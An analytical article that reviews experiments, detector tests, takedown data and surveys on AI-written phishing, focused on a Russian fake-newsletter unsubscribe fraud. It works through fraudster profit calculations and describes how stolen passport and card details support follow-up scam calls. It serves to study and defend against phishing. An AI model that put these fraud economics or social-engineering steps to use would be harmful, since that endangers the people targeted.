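*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 employees of a large American public university. Lateral phishing emails appear to come from inside the recipient's organisation. The AI-written emails were about as effective as those by communications professionals, which is still worrying because a fraudster who can't afford a professional writer could get similar results from a chatbot.

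Czybik and colleagues also summarise two larger trials. Weinz and colleagues tested 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, but AI-written emails were more effective than traditional phishing only in some cases. Sniegowski sent emails to 23,743 people and reported that text from specially trained models often seemed more credible.

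An earlier experiment by Heiding's group came closer to a fake shop newsletter, because all the emails were aimed at Starbucks customers. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, tested 112 people and reported ranges instead of single click rates:

- An existing generic phishing email: 19–28%.
- Emails by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time: 30–44%.
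- Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing phishing: 69–79%.
- Emails that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad: 43–81%.

GPT-4's emails did better than the generic email but much worse than those written by people following the rules. Every group received an email aimed at Starbucks customers, so the choice of brand can't explain the difference. But participants had reason to trust an unexpected offer. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing emails and used their survey answers to personalise the messages. A Russian who receives a fake newsletter has had no such introduction, unless they subscribe to the shop's real mailings.

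### The trial with older volunteers

Older people are frequent targets of fraud, but most of the trials above used students or employees. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to test 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. An ethics board approved the study. The volunteers agreed to take part in research on email behaviour, and each received one to three AI-written emails.

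Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked, or 11%. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the click rate per email was 4.5%. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual, because they knew about the study and several messages arrived within a few days. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

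The trial confirms that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but it had no human-written or generic emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI-written emails deceive more of them. One of the successful emails offered free coffee at a charity event, which is more like a shop's advertisement than the offer of a research job is.

According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, five of the nine email texts drew clicks, and none of the five came from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The samples are too small to rank the chatbots. Only 33 emails came from ChatGPT's models, and if each had the average 4.5% chance of drawing a click, there would still be about a 22% chance that none of them did.

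### When personal details backfire

There is some evidence that mistakes of the kind Nazarenko described in July, such as naming the wrong city, put people off. In *Artificial Scams*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) found that 8 of 28 people clicked on personalised AI emails, while 1 of 28 clicked on a generic one. None of the five people the AI addressed by the wrong name clicked. Two recipients replied to point out errors.

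These numbers are very small. Even if names had no effect, there would be a 16% chance that all eight clicks came from the 23 people with correct names. People weren't randomly assigned to the two main groups either. Those who received personalised emails had signed up through a form, so they might have expected a message, while the others came from a university address list and received theirs three weeks later.

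In the Braunschweig experiment, employees with the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of personalised AI emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had more material, it tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject, so its emails contained fewer concrete facts. People with large public profiles may also be more wary. Having more information about someone therefore doesn't necessarily help a fraudster write a more effective email.

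Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied personal detail in finer steps, asking 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. When the emails named only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. This rose to 43.0% when the emails also drew on their name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew every email was fake, so these figures are stated intentions and probably overestimate real clicks.

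In 220 of their 329 comments about personal details, participants said the details made an email more convincing. In the other 109, they said the details made it less convincing, often because the details were wrong or vague. One participant, who never wrote lesson plans, noticed that an email mentioned them.

### From a click to a completed form

Most of the links in these experiments offered something the recipient might want, such as a research job or a free coffee. Someone who clicked a false unsubscribe link in a fake Lampa newsletter would probably be trying to stop receiving offers.

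This could reverse the effect of personalisation. If the fake newsletter advertises exactly the lamp she was looking for, she has less reason to unsubscribe. The fraudster needs her to believe that Lampa sent the email and still find it annoying. AI could make the email more believable by copying the shop's style, but a higher click rate on attractive offers doesn't show that more people would click to unsubscribe.

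A recipient who clicks a phishing link still has to complete the form, and researchers can measure whether they do. The review *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes an experiment that directed 2,624 students to a fake university portal that asked for their login details, and *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* describes questioning 34 employees who had entered data. But the Braunschweig trial, the trial with older volunteers and Heiding's two best-known experiments counted only clicks.

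A request for a passport number could put off many of the people who clicked. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 123 of 161 comments about what an email asked for were negative, and participants treated requests for passwords or sensitive documents as warning signs. By contrast, 72 of 95 comments about rewards, favours and other benefits were positive, which suggests that an advertisement is a good disguise.

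The weakness may be smaller than the survey suggests, because participants saw the suspicious request in the email itself. In the July trick, Olga sees the request only after clicking, when she may feel she has nearly finished.

The setting also differs, since most of the trials tested students and university staff in the United States, Germany or Italy, and none tested Russian-language newsletters. The null results for AI writing are probably the easiest to apply elsewhere, because an ordinary shop newsletter is short and formulaic and leaves little room for skilled writing. The exact click rates are the least useful, because they ranged from under 4% to over 50% depending on the topic and the recipients.

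### How cheaper writing can increase fraud

AI doesn't need to make an email more persuasive to increase the amount of fraud. It can do so by making unprofitable frauds profitable. A fraudster's average return can be written as:

return per message = delivery rate × submission rate × value of the data − cost per message

The submission rate here is the share of people who complete the form after the email reaches their inbox. The following numbers are invented. Half of the emails reach an inbox, one in 500 of those leads to a completed form, and each completed form is worth $5. The average income is 0.5 × 0.002 × $5 = $0.005, or half a cent per message sent. Sending a message costs a tenth of a cent. A person charges $10 to imitate one company's newsletter, while using a language model to do it costs 10 cents.

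| Imitated company | Emails sent | Income | Sending cost | Profit if a person writes | Profit if AI writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental clinic | 300 | $1.50 | $0.30 | −$8.80 | $1.10 |
| Supermarket chain | 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $3,990 | $3,999.90 |

AI hardly matters for the supermarket, because the fraudster can spread the $10 over a million recipients. For the clinic, it turns a loss into a small profit. A human-written imitation is profitable only if the list has more than 2,500 addresses, but an AI-written one is profitable with more than 25. Imitating 1,000 such clinics would mean 300,000 more emails and about 300 more victims, even though the emails would be no more convincing.

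The result also depends on costs other than writing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that fraudsters spend about one cent per email on new domains, because spam filters block domains that send too many emails. At that price, every mailing in the table would lose money, regardless of how it was written. Cheaper writing increases fraud only if the cost of writing was what limited it.

Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, which discusses the 101-person experiment, argues that full automation makes personalised phishing as cheap as mass mail. Assuming Russian wages and $136 per successful fraud, Heiding and colleagues estimated that automated AI phishing earns $94.80 an hour more than an ordinary job, while expert phishing earns $2 an hour less. They also assumed that the fraud succeeds with 2.35% of people who click, a rate they borrowed from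 legitimate marketing because they found no credible figure for how many clicks lead to a loss.

Their comparison also counts 30 minutes of the human expert's time for every email, even though everyone in the expert group received the same one. If the 30 minutes covered 25 recipients, the expert would earn about $81 an hour more than in an ordinary job, not far below the figure for AI. The researchers reasonably point out that one text won't suit a large and varied group, but a shop sends the same newsletter to all its customers, so a fraudster who copies it can also send everyone one text.

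Personalisation cost $0.03 per email in Braunschweig, six times the income per message in the invented example. If it raised submissions by 80%, as it did clicks, then by the same formula a completed form would have to be worth more than about $38 to cover the extra cost. Card details could be worth that much, though a name and phone number might not be.

Asking for more data involves a similar trade-off. Suppose passport and card numbers raise the value of a completed form from $5 to $50. The longer form then earns more as long as fewer than nine tenths of the people who would have completed the short one give up. If the fraudster only wants phone numbers for later calls, the extra questions drive people away for no benefit. This may explain why, according to Shcherbachenko, the forms only sometimes ask for passport and card details.

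## Tests of the defences: advice, training, filters and site blocking

In July, Shcherbachenko advised people not to follow links in suspicious emails, not to enter personal data, and to check the sender's address. The rule about data is the most useful against this fraud, because people can follow it without recognising the fake. Training people to recognise phishing lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points in a trial with almost 20,000 hospital staff. Mail filters and site blocking don't depend on the reader, but most of the filters in one large test did worse on AI-written phishing, and a site can collect a lot of data in a few hours, so blocking may come too late.

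### The July advice

The rule about links covers only suspicious emails, so Olga can follow it and still click on a link in a good imitation of a Lampa newsletter. But she can refuse to give data even when she is certain that Lampa sent the email. The shop needs at most her email address to remove her from its list, so a request for her passport number is wrong whoever sent it. Refusing would also protect her if criminals broke into Lampa's account at its mailing service and sent the email from the shop's real domain. It wouldn't protect her from a link that downloads malicious software or one that only confirms that somebody reads her mail.

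Some evidence suggests that people are more careful with forms than with links. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university. Staff clicked in 12.5% of cases, but entered login details in only 3.0% of cases in the campaigns that asked for them. The two figures don't cover exactly the same campaigns, so the gap is approximate. Nobody appears to have tested the rule "never give personal data to unsubscribe" in a trial, and people who know it might still forget it when a form includes a plausible reason for asking.

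Checking the address takes attention, which people often don't give to an advertisement. Talker Research surveyed workers in August 2025 for Yubico, which sells security keys. Of those who had fallen for phishing, 25% said they had been in a rush.

Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025), in *URL Inspection Tasks*, argue that inattention, more than a lack of education, is one of the main reasons phishing works. They designed small tasks, such as retyping the domain name, that make users read a web address before the link opens. They tested the tasks online with 2,673 people from three cultures with different languages and alphabets. The tasks significantly reduced successful phishing and helped most with difficult addresses, such as near-copies of real ones.

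So checking addresses can work if something makes people do it, but it would work less well for Olga's newsletters. She might notice the name lampa-sale.example while retyping it, but she would also have to know that the shop uses lampa.example. She would also often have to retype unfamiliar domains that were safe, because genuine newsletters use tracking links.

### Recognising a fake or just being suspicious

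Somebody who calls every email a fake will catch all the phishing, but this doesn't mean they can recognise it. To measure recognition, researchers need to know two things:

- The hit rate, which is the share of phishing emails that people call phishing.
- The false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine emails that people call phishing.

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of the senses, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

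d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who can't tell the two kinds of email apart has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0 however suspicious they are. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses the same method to separate people's general tendency to distrust what they read from their ability to tell real and fake news apart.

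In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants judging made-up workplace emails caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. These rates give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell two categories apart) of 1.88, which is fairly good. For comparison, listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* averaged 1.30 at telling generic AI-generated voices from human ones.

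Suppose the participants then took a course and caught 90% of the phishing. The table shows two ways this could happen. The last two rows are invented.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Genuine emails flagged among 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 74.7% | 11.2% | 1.9 | 11 |
| More suspicious after it | 90% | 27% | 1.9 | 27 |
| Better at recognising phishing after it | 90% | 11% | 2.5 | 11 |

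Both courses would score the same on a test that used only phishing emails. But if one marketing email in a hundred is fake, the suspicious reader rejects 27 genuine emails for each fake one avoided. People who get that many false alarms may stop following the advice.

Each additional warning sign in the NEST-Phish emails raised participants' odds of judging a phishing email correctly by about 46%, and lowered their odds of judging a genuine email correctly by about 32%. By this estimate, if a language model removed two typical signs from a phishing email that 74.7% of people would catch, only about 58% would catch it. The estimate is rough because some signs matter more than others.

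The results for AI-written targeted phishing are worse. Raters in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* found the AI-written emails 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless emails, but found real phishing 1.61 points more suspicious. If people avoided emails according to those ratings, they would probably avoid harmless emails more often than AI-written fakes, and their d′ would be below zero. However, the AI-written emails were personalised, so a fake newsletter with the same text for everyone might arouse more suspicion.

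The survey for Yubico included a much larger test, with 18,000 workers in nine countries. Shown a phishing email, 46% correctly said that AI had written it, and the rest thought a person had written it or weren't sure. These results are hard to use because the questions confuse authorship with fraud. Someone can wrongly think a person wrote an email and still see that it is a scam.

Only 30% of the workers recognised a genuine email as genuine. If the other 70% had all called it a fake, the false-alarm rate would be 70%, above the 46% hit rate, and d′ would be about −0.6, but d′ could be positive if most were unsure. Either way, many people already distrust real mail, so telling them to be more suspicious is unlikely to help much.

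People who are good at recognising fake emails may still act unsafely. Chen and colleagues point out that many studies only ask people whether an email is phishing or AI-written, and there is little evidence on how well those judgments predict whether people click, give away data or pay.

### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured behaviour by analysing a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation. The employer randomly assigned the staff to four training groups and a control group. Over eight months of 2023, it sent each person one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different texts in total.

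Anyone in a training group who clicked the link landed on a page of anti-phishing advice. Depending on the group, this was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked. People in the control group saw an ordinary error page. The table shows the click rates for half of the texts, with a simple average of the four training groups:

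| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |

Across all ten texts, the average difference in click rate was 1.7 percentage points. If a fraudster sent a typical one of these emails to 1,000 employees, about 138 would click without the training and about 120 with it. The choice of text made a much larger difference, with overall click rates ranging from 1.8% to 30.8%. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

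Most people learned little because they received little training. Only staff who clicked saw the advice, typically about 10% in a given month. Over half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. The employer's compulsory annual course didn't noticeably help either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

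The interactive exercise was more promising. Employees who had completed it at least once were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who were given the exercise but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. If that were the whole explanation, employees who completed the fixed page should also have clicked less, but they didn't. Those who completed several fixed pages were more likely to click, perhaps because only people who click often get the chance to complete several.

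The 1.7-point result may not apply to all training. The trial took place at one employer, and the error page may itself have warned some people in the control group. Most staff also ignored the training, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they engaged with it. Ho and colleagues didn't study whether training made people report phishing faster, which could help protect everyone else.

The trial counted clicks, which is its most important limitation when applied to the July fraud. Training would have looked useless if it taught people to refuse the form but they still clicked as often as before. The headline of the university's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, also slightly overstates the result, since the trained groups did click less.

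### Trials with other results

Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial whose result was less favourable to training than the one at UC San Diego Health. Among 14,000 company employees followed for 15 months, those who received training after a click did worse than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they clicked again, so the reminder may matter more than the content of the training.

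Training programmes without a control group can look much more successful than they are. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes one such programme, in which an employer sent more than 13,000 simulated emails during 2024, including a baseline round in January before the training. Nobody received the same text twice, so a simple comparison of January with later months would partly measure how tempting each email was. At UC San Diego Health, changing the topic of the simulated email from the vacation policy to a password reset would have cut the click rate from 31% to 2% without any training.

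*Breaking Bad Email Habits* covers 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Some people click often whether or not they see a training page after a click, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the training. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank from almost 11 percentage points to between 1.4 and 7.1.

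The design of the training page also mattered. The remaining tendency to click again largely disappeared when the page explained how emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages. It became slightly stronger when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. This raises doubts about the July advice, which also relies on noticing signs. A short instruction, such as to press the real spam button or refuse to fill in the form, may be easier to remember.

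A more recent pilot had better results. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people whose training matched their own weaknesses scored 93 on a quiz, compared with 85 after a commercial course and 82 without training. However, the pilot used an academic sample, and people taking a quiz know to look for phishing. Ho and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies of training also had encouraging results, partly because volunteers spend time on material that busy employees skip.

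### How filters cope with AI-written phishing

Some phishing will reach people however well they are trained. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, half of which its filter blocks. Even if the filter caught 99.9% of malicious emails, about 15,000 a month could get through, or roughly two for every three employees.

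Language models can also detect phishing emails. In the journal version of their 101-person experiment, Heiding and colleagues used one as a detector, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in their larger test set with no false alarms. It did much better than the people in the NEST-Phish study. However, a mail service needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and confirming that requires testing on a very large number of genuine emails.

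At the Russian security company F6, about one corporate message in 7,700 was malicious. At that rate, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of genuine messages would stop more than seven of them for every malicious one.

Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors on human-written and AI-written emails, without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written emails, and the tenth rose only from 0.22 to 0.27. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written emails, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, a widely used free spam filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

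The human-written and AI-written emails came from different collections, so AI may not explain the whole decline. But Chen and colleagues found a plausible reason for some of it. Phishing used more persuasive language than honest mail in human-written text, but this difference largely disappeared in AI-written text because the honest emails had become more persuasive too. Real marketing emails could be especially hard for a detector to classify, since their purpose is to persuade.

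Other researchers have reported much higher scores for detectors that analyse writing style. Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, reached 96% accuracy. But they acknowledge that they used only 63 emails and one language model, GPT-4, and that their results may not apply to every email service.

A fraudster can easily switch to another language model. To test detectors against such a switch, Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026), in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, collected 4,986 phishing emails from three models and 5,000 written by people. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses AI-written emails or wrongly flags human-written ones. A detector trained and tested on the same model's emails scored 0.999, but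 its score dropped by an average of 0.28 on another model's emails.

Most of that loss came from the detector's cut-off, which was in the wrong place for the new model. The detector still gave AI-written emails higher scores than human-written ones. In the terms used for human readers, its sensitivity was intact, but it flagged too many emails or too few. Resetting the cut-off with a small sample of the new model's emails reduced the loss to 4 points. Training the detector on emails from all three models gave a score of 0.997 on each.

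The detector scored highly at distinguishing phishing emails written by a language model from those written by people. The experiment included no genuine emails, so the scores don't show whether the detector can identify phishing or stop it.

Besides the text, mail services can check the sender's domain, where the links lead and how many similar messages have just arrived. A language model doesn't change any of these by writing better. Tests based only on text therefore probably understate how well Yandex and Pochta Mail protect their users, but neither service has published the share of AI-written phishing it misses.

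### How quickly phishing sites disappear

If Olga clicks a link in a fake newsletter, a takedown can still protect her by making the form unreachable. The security group Solar reported faster blocking. According to Ivanov, the average time to block a phishing site fell from 22 hours to 3.5 in the first half of 2026, and the share blocked within a day rose from 54% to 81%.

The 3.5 hours is probably a median, meaning that half of the sites now last longer than that. It can't be an ordinary average of all the sites, because the 19% that stayed online for more than 24 hours would alone bring the average to at least 0.19 × 24 = 4.6 hours. A median would also fit the earlier figures, since 54% of sites disappearing within 24 hours is consistent with a median of 22 hours.

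The speed also varies between campaigns. Solar's Alexander Vurasko said his team quickly learned to deal with the automated campaigns of March and April, and those sites disappeared within an hour of going online. In June, when new campaigns imitated other brands, the median time rose to almost five hours. Fraudsters may therefore gain some time by imitating a company nobody has imitated before.

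Vurasko credited automation for the improvement. Solar's system finds phishing sites and sends requests to withdraw their domains with very little human involvement. Foreign registrars and hosting companies now also respond faster.

Igor Bederov of Internet-Rozysk instead credited the government. He pointed to the state Antifraud system, fully operational since 1 March 2026, and to a pilot project that since June 2025 has let the authorities block phishing sites without going to court. He said Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre, the central bank and telecoms operators exchange data automatically instead of checking sites by hand.

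Both explanations are plausible, and the timing doesn't show which is right. Antifraud was fully running for only four of the six months, while the court-free procedure covered all six. But Vurasko's account better explains why the speed varied so much between campaigns, since the state system didn't change between April and June.

Bederov supported his argument with Roskomnadzor's monthly totals for March and May. Vedomosti's *РКН заблокировал свыше 2500 фишинговых ресурсов* (2026) gives the July figure, and the totals for September and October come from the Moskva news agency and ComNews:

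| Month in 2026 | Phishing resources blocked by Roskomnadzor |
|---|---|
| March | Over 10,000 |
| May | Over 7,000 |
| July | Over 2,500 |
| September | 2,484 |
| October | 4,721 |

The number of blocked sites fell by about three quarters between March and July, just before Shcherbachenko's warning. Complaints about phishing in the .ru and .рф zones apparently more than doubled that summer, so the drop doesn't mean that phishing fell. The automated campaigns in March and April may have inflated the totals for those months. Registrars can also withdraw a Russian domain without Roskomnadzor blocking it, so complaints can rise without more blocks. The totals don't show how long each site was online.

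### What a few hours online still allows

The damage depends on how soon people open the email. Suppose half of the eventual victims would complete the form within h hours of the mailing, half of the rest within the next h hours, and so on. If the form goes online with the mailing and disappears after T hours, it collects this share of the data it would otherwise have collected:

share collected = 1 − (1/2)^(T/h)

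The values of h in the table are invented, but the times online match those that Solar reported:

| Time for half the victims to respond | Online for 1 hour | Online for 3.5 hours | Online for 5 hours | Online for 22 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 6 hours | 11% | 33% | 44% | 92% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 10% | 13% | 47% |

Suppose a fake Lampa mailing would produce 100 completed forms if the site stayed up, half of them within six hours. Cutting the site's life from 22 hours to 3.5 would reduce the number of victims from 92 to 33. If half of the forms were completed in the first hour, the same cut would save only about nine people.

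Site blocking may work better against fake marketing emails than against urgent ones. Nobody has to read an advertisement immediately, so a recipient might not open it until the evening, after the site has been blocked. Yandex says spammers now send mailings in small batches over the day, which also makes later recipients more likely to find a dead link. But fraudsters can replace a blocked site with a new one, and if a mailing uses 20 lookalike domains, about four will still be online after a day at Solar's current rate.

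Exposure may also last longer than Solar's figures indicate. If Solar measures from when it detects a site, its figures leave out the hours before detection. Links that turn malicious only after the first security check, like those F6 found, could delay detection further.

Taking down a site doesn't help people who have already completed its form. Olga can cancel a bank card in minutes, but changing her phone number is inconvenient and replacing her passport takes much longer. A fraudster could therefore use her details in a phone call weeks after the site is gone.

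## Surveys, leak records and crime figures on the victims

In 2025 about one in eight Russian internet users received fraudulent messages that asked for passport details, card details or similar data. This is the official figure closest to the July fraud, but it doesn't show how many people answered. The Central Bank's figures on stolen money don't either, because someone who gives away only a name and phone number loses no money at first. If a caller uses those details weeks later to take their savings, the victim will probably report it as phone fraud.

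### Who receives such messages

The one-in-eight figure comes from a survey of internet users aged 15 and over by Rosstat, the state statistics agency. Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) analysed the results in *Россияне все чаще сталкиваются с угрозами кибербезопасности* (2026):

| Share of internet users who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received spam | 26.8% | 26.2% | 35.9% | 42.0% | 44.7% |
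| Received fraudulent messages asking for data | 3.2% | 3.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Landed on a fake website | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

Fraudulent messages more than tripled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. AI may not be the cause, since spam and visits to fake websites also rose that year, and the growth in fraudulent messages slowed afterwards while language models kept improving. HSE doesn't separate AI-written messages from the rest, and the Yubico survey suggested that recipients would struggle to tell them apart.

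More than half of users reported no spam in 2025, which is hard to believe given the billions of spam emails that Russian mail services handle. Some people may never open their spam folder, and others may have forgotten. The survey therefore measures what people notice and remember. It can easily miss a good imitation of a shop's newsletter, because people who were fooled think it was real and others may remember it as ordinary spam. The July emails also don't request a passport number themselves but link to a form that does, so a victim might not recognise her experience in the survey question.

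### Tired of security and tired of email

Kaspersky, Pochta Mail and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail published a survey in November 2026 about how people cope with everyday digital risks. CNews reported that 60% of respondents had felt tired of monitoring their online security at least occasionally in the past month. It also reported that 36% had at least once ignored a security matter because they didn't want to spend time and effort on it, and 9% had closed security warnings. Closing warnings is relevant to the July fraud because a browser warning may be the last protection before a reader reaches a fake form.

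"At least occasionally" includes anyone who felt tired even once. The headline also applied the 60% to Russians in general, but whether that is justified depends on how the sponsors found their respondents. *Dangerous online habits of Russians that help hackers revealed* (www1.ru, 2024) describes an earlier joint survey in which Kaspersky and Mail.ru questioned 1,867 Mail.ru users aged 18 to 70. If they recruited people the same way in 2026, the result describes only Mail.ru users, and perhaps mainly those willing to answer questions about security.

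The sponsors also benefit if people conclude that they can't stay vigilant by themselves, because Kaspersky sells software that protects people with little effort on their part and Pochta Mail promotes its filters. That conclusion may still be right. The US standards agency NIST described similar behaviour much earlier, such as reusing an old password because it is easy to remember, in *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*.

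In July, Nazarenko said that people fed up with spam press "unsubscribe" almost automatically, whereas the November respondents were fed up with security. A Kaspersky survey from June is closer to his point. According to CNews, more than half of the Russians surveyed were tired of constant notifications and of being online.

Both results make his claim more plausible, but neither measures clicks. Tiredness could even protect some people by leading them to delete every advertisement unopened. To test the claim, a mail service could check whether people who receive more marketing email spend less time on a message before clicking its unsubscribe link.

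### What people say about their own caution

Other surveys are much more reassuring. In one that Pochta Mail and Hi-Tech Mail published in October 2026, 96% of respondents said they assess the safety of all incoming emails and attachments, according to CNews. Almost seven in ten became wary when an email promised gifts, payments or similar benefits, and 58% distrusted suspicious links or attachments. Only 22% doubted a message because it was unexpected.

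The 96% is hard to take literally. A month later, 36% of respondents in the fatigue survey admitted ignoring security at least once. The two surveys may have covered different people, and ignoring security can mean using a weak password rather than trusting an email, but hardly anyone can carefully assess every message. At UC San Diego Health, where researchers recorded behaviour instead of asking about it, more than half of the staff clicked on at least one simulated phishing email.

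Survey questions about "suspicious" links have the same weakness as Shcherbachenko's advice. In www1.ru's *Poll Shows Most Russians Install Unverified Apps from the Web* (2025), 90% of 3,200 people said they avoid suspicious links. Someone who clicks on a convincing fake can honestly give that answer, because the link didn't look suspicious to them. The finding that most install unverified apps suggests that many people who say they avoid suspicious links take considerable risks elsewhere.

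The largest of the surveys asked about experience as well as habits. The Sodruzhestvo platform and Finance Mail, a personal finance site, questioned more than 12,000 people aged 16 and over from all regions between 7 and 18 September 2026. CNews reported these answers:

- Almost 55% had personally encountered fraudsters in the previous six months.
- 48.17% said they hadn't fallen for the fraudsters' tricks.
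- 8.24% had relatives or acquaintances who lost money or took out a loan.
- 18.31% had heard of such cases but didn't know the victims.
- 15.5% said nobody around them had encountered fraudsters.

If the 48.17% is a share of all respondents, up to 7% of the sample, or about 800 of 12,000 people, encountered fraudsters and didn't say they had resisted. The other answers support this reading, because the 55% and the last three figures add up to about 97%, as they would if each person chose one answer. Some of these people may have lost money, and others may have given away data or been unsure what happened. One participant's child, for example, entered bank card details on a phishing site, but the family avoided a charge.

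The survey covers every kind of fraud, including phone calls, and counts only the frauds people recognised. More than 70% of respondents rated their financial literacy as fair or high, but CNews noted that these ratings may not reflect the ability to spot a fraud. Someone who filled in a fake unsubscribe form in August and had noticed nothing by mid-September would probably have said she hadn't been fooled.

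### What 4.5 billion stolen records means

InfoWatch, a Russian company that sells software to prevent data leaks, estimates that hackers and fraudsters stole more than 4.5 billion records of personal data in Russia from 2023 to 2025. It puts the worldwide total at 101.5 billion. Sostav.ru included both figures at the end of its story about the Shcherbachenko interview but reported nothing linking the leaks to the July emails.

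Russia has roughly 146 million people, so 4.5 billion records would be about 31 per person. A record is usually one entry in a database, and one person can have many. If Olga has placed three orders with Lampa and the shop's database has one entry per order, a thief who copies it takes three records about her. Her delivery company may hold three more for the same parcels. Hackers also republish old leaks and combine them into new collections, so an estimate can count the same entry twice unless somebody removes the duplicates.

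The number of records is also a poor measure of harm, because one record may contain only an email address and another a full name, passport number and home address. With 4.5 billion records, fraudsters can probably find something about most Russian adults, but the total doesn't show how many people they could email with an accurate detail about a recent purchase.

Shop and delivery records would be the most useful for a fake marketing email. With Olga's name, email address and last order, a fraudster could write to her about bulbs for the lamp she owns. Experiments suggest that accurate details raise click rates. Adding them doesn't require AI, since ordinary mailing software has long filled in names and products from a table, but a language model can make the surrounding sentence sound natural.

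Leaked data go out of date, which may explain both the mistakes Nazarenko described and why fraudsters use a form when they can already obtain so many records. Olga's entry from 2023 may contain a phone number she no longer uses, but if she completes the form, she supplies her current one and shows that she responds to such emails.

### How fraudsters can use each item on the form

The items on the fake forms have different uses and different limits:

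| Item | Possible use | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | More phishing, or attempts to log in with passwords from old leaks | The sender already has it, and unique passwords make it less useful |
| Phone number | Calls or messages from a supposed bank, shop or official | The caller still has to persuade the victim to do something |
| Passport details | Making a caller sound official, or applying for a loan or service in the victim's name | Lenders and other companies often make further checks |
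| Card details | Payments in online shops | Many banks ask the cardholder to confirm with a code, and she can block the card |

These details are more useful to a fraudster together than separately. If a bank requires a code for online payments, a fraudster with only Olga's card number may get no further. If he also has her phone and passport numbers, he can call her pretending to be from the bank's security department, read out her passport number as proof, and ask for the code, saying he needs it to stop a theft. She may find the call convincing because a stranger shouldn't know those details.

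### What the Central Bank counts

The Central Bank publishes quarterly figures on transfers and payments made "without the voluntary consent" of bank customers. The term includes payments that a thief makes with stolen card details and payments that customers are tricked into making themselves. In the third quarter of 2026 the total was 7.25 billion roubles, according to Kommersant, or about $88 million at the exchange rate on the day of publication. That was 11.3% less than a year earlier.

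The number of operations rose at the same time. Prime's *Число мошеннических операций против клиентов банков РФ выросло до 477,4 тысяч* (2026) gives the totals for both quarters, and its companion item, *Банки в III квартале отразили 15,7 миллиона попыток похитить деньги у клиентов* (2026), gives the number of thefts that banks prevented:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
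| Money taken, in roubles | About 7.35 billion | 7.25 billion | −1.4% |
| Successful operations | 458,600 | 477,400 | +4% |
| Average amount, in roubles | About 16,000 | About 15,200 | −5% |
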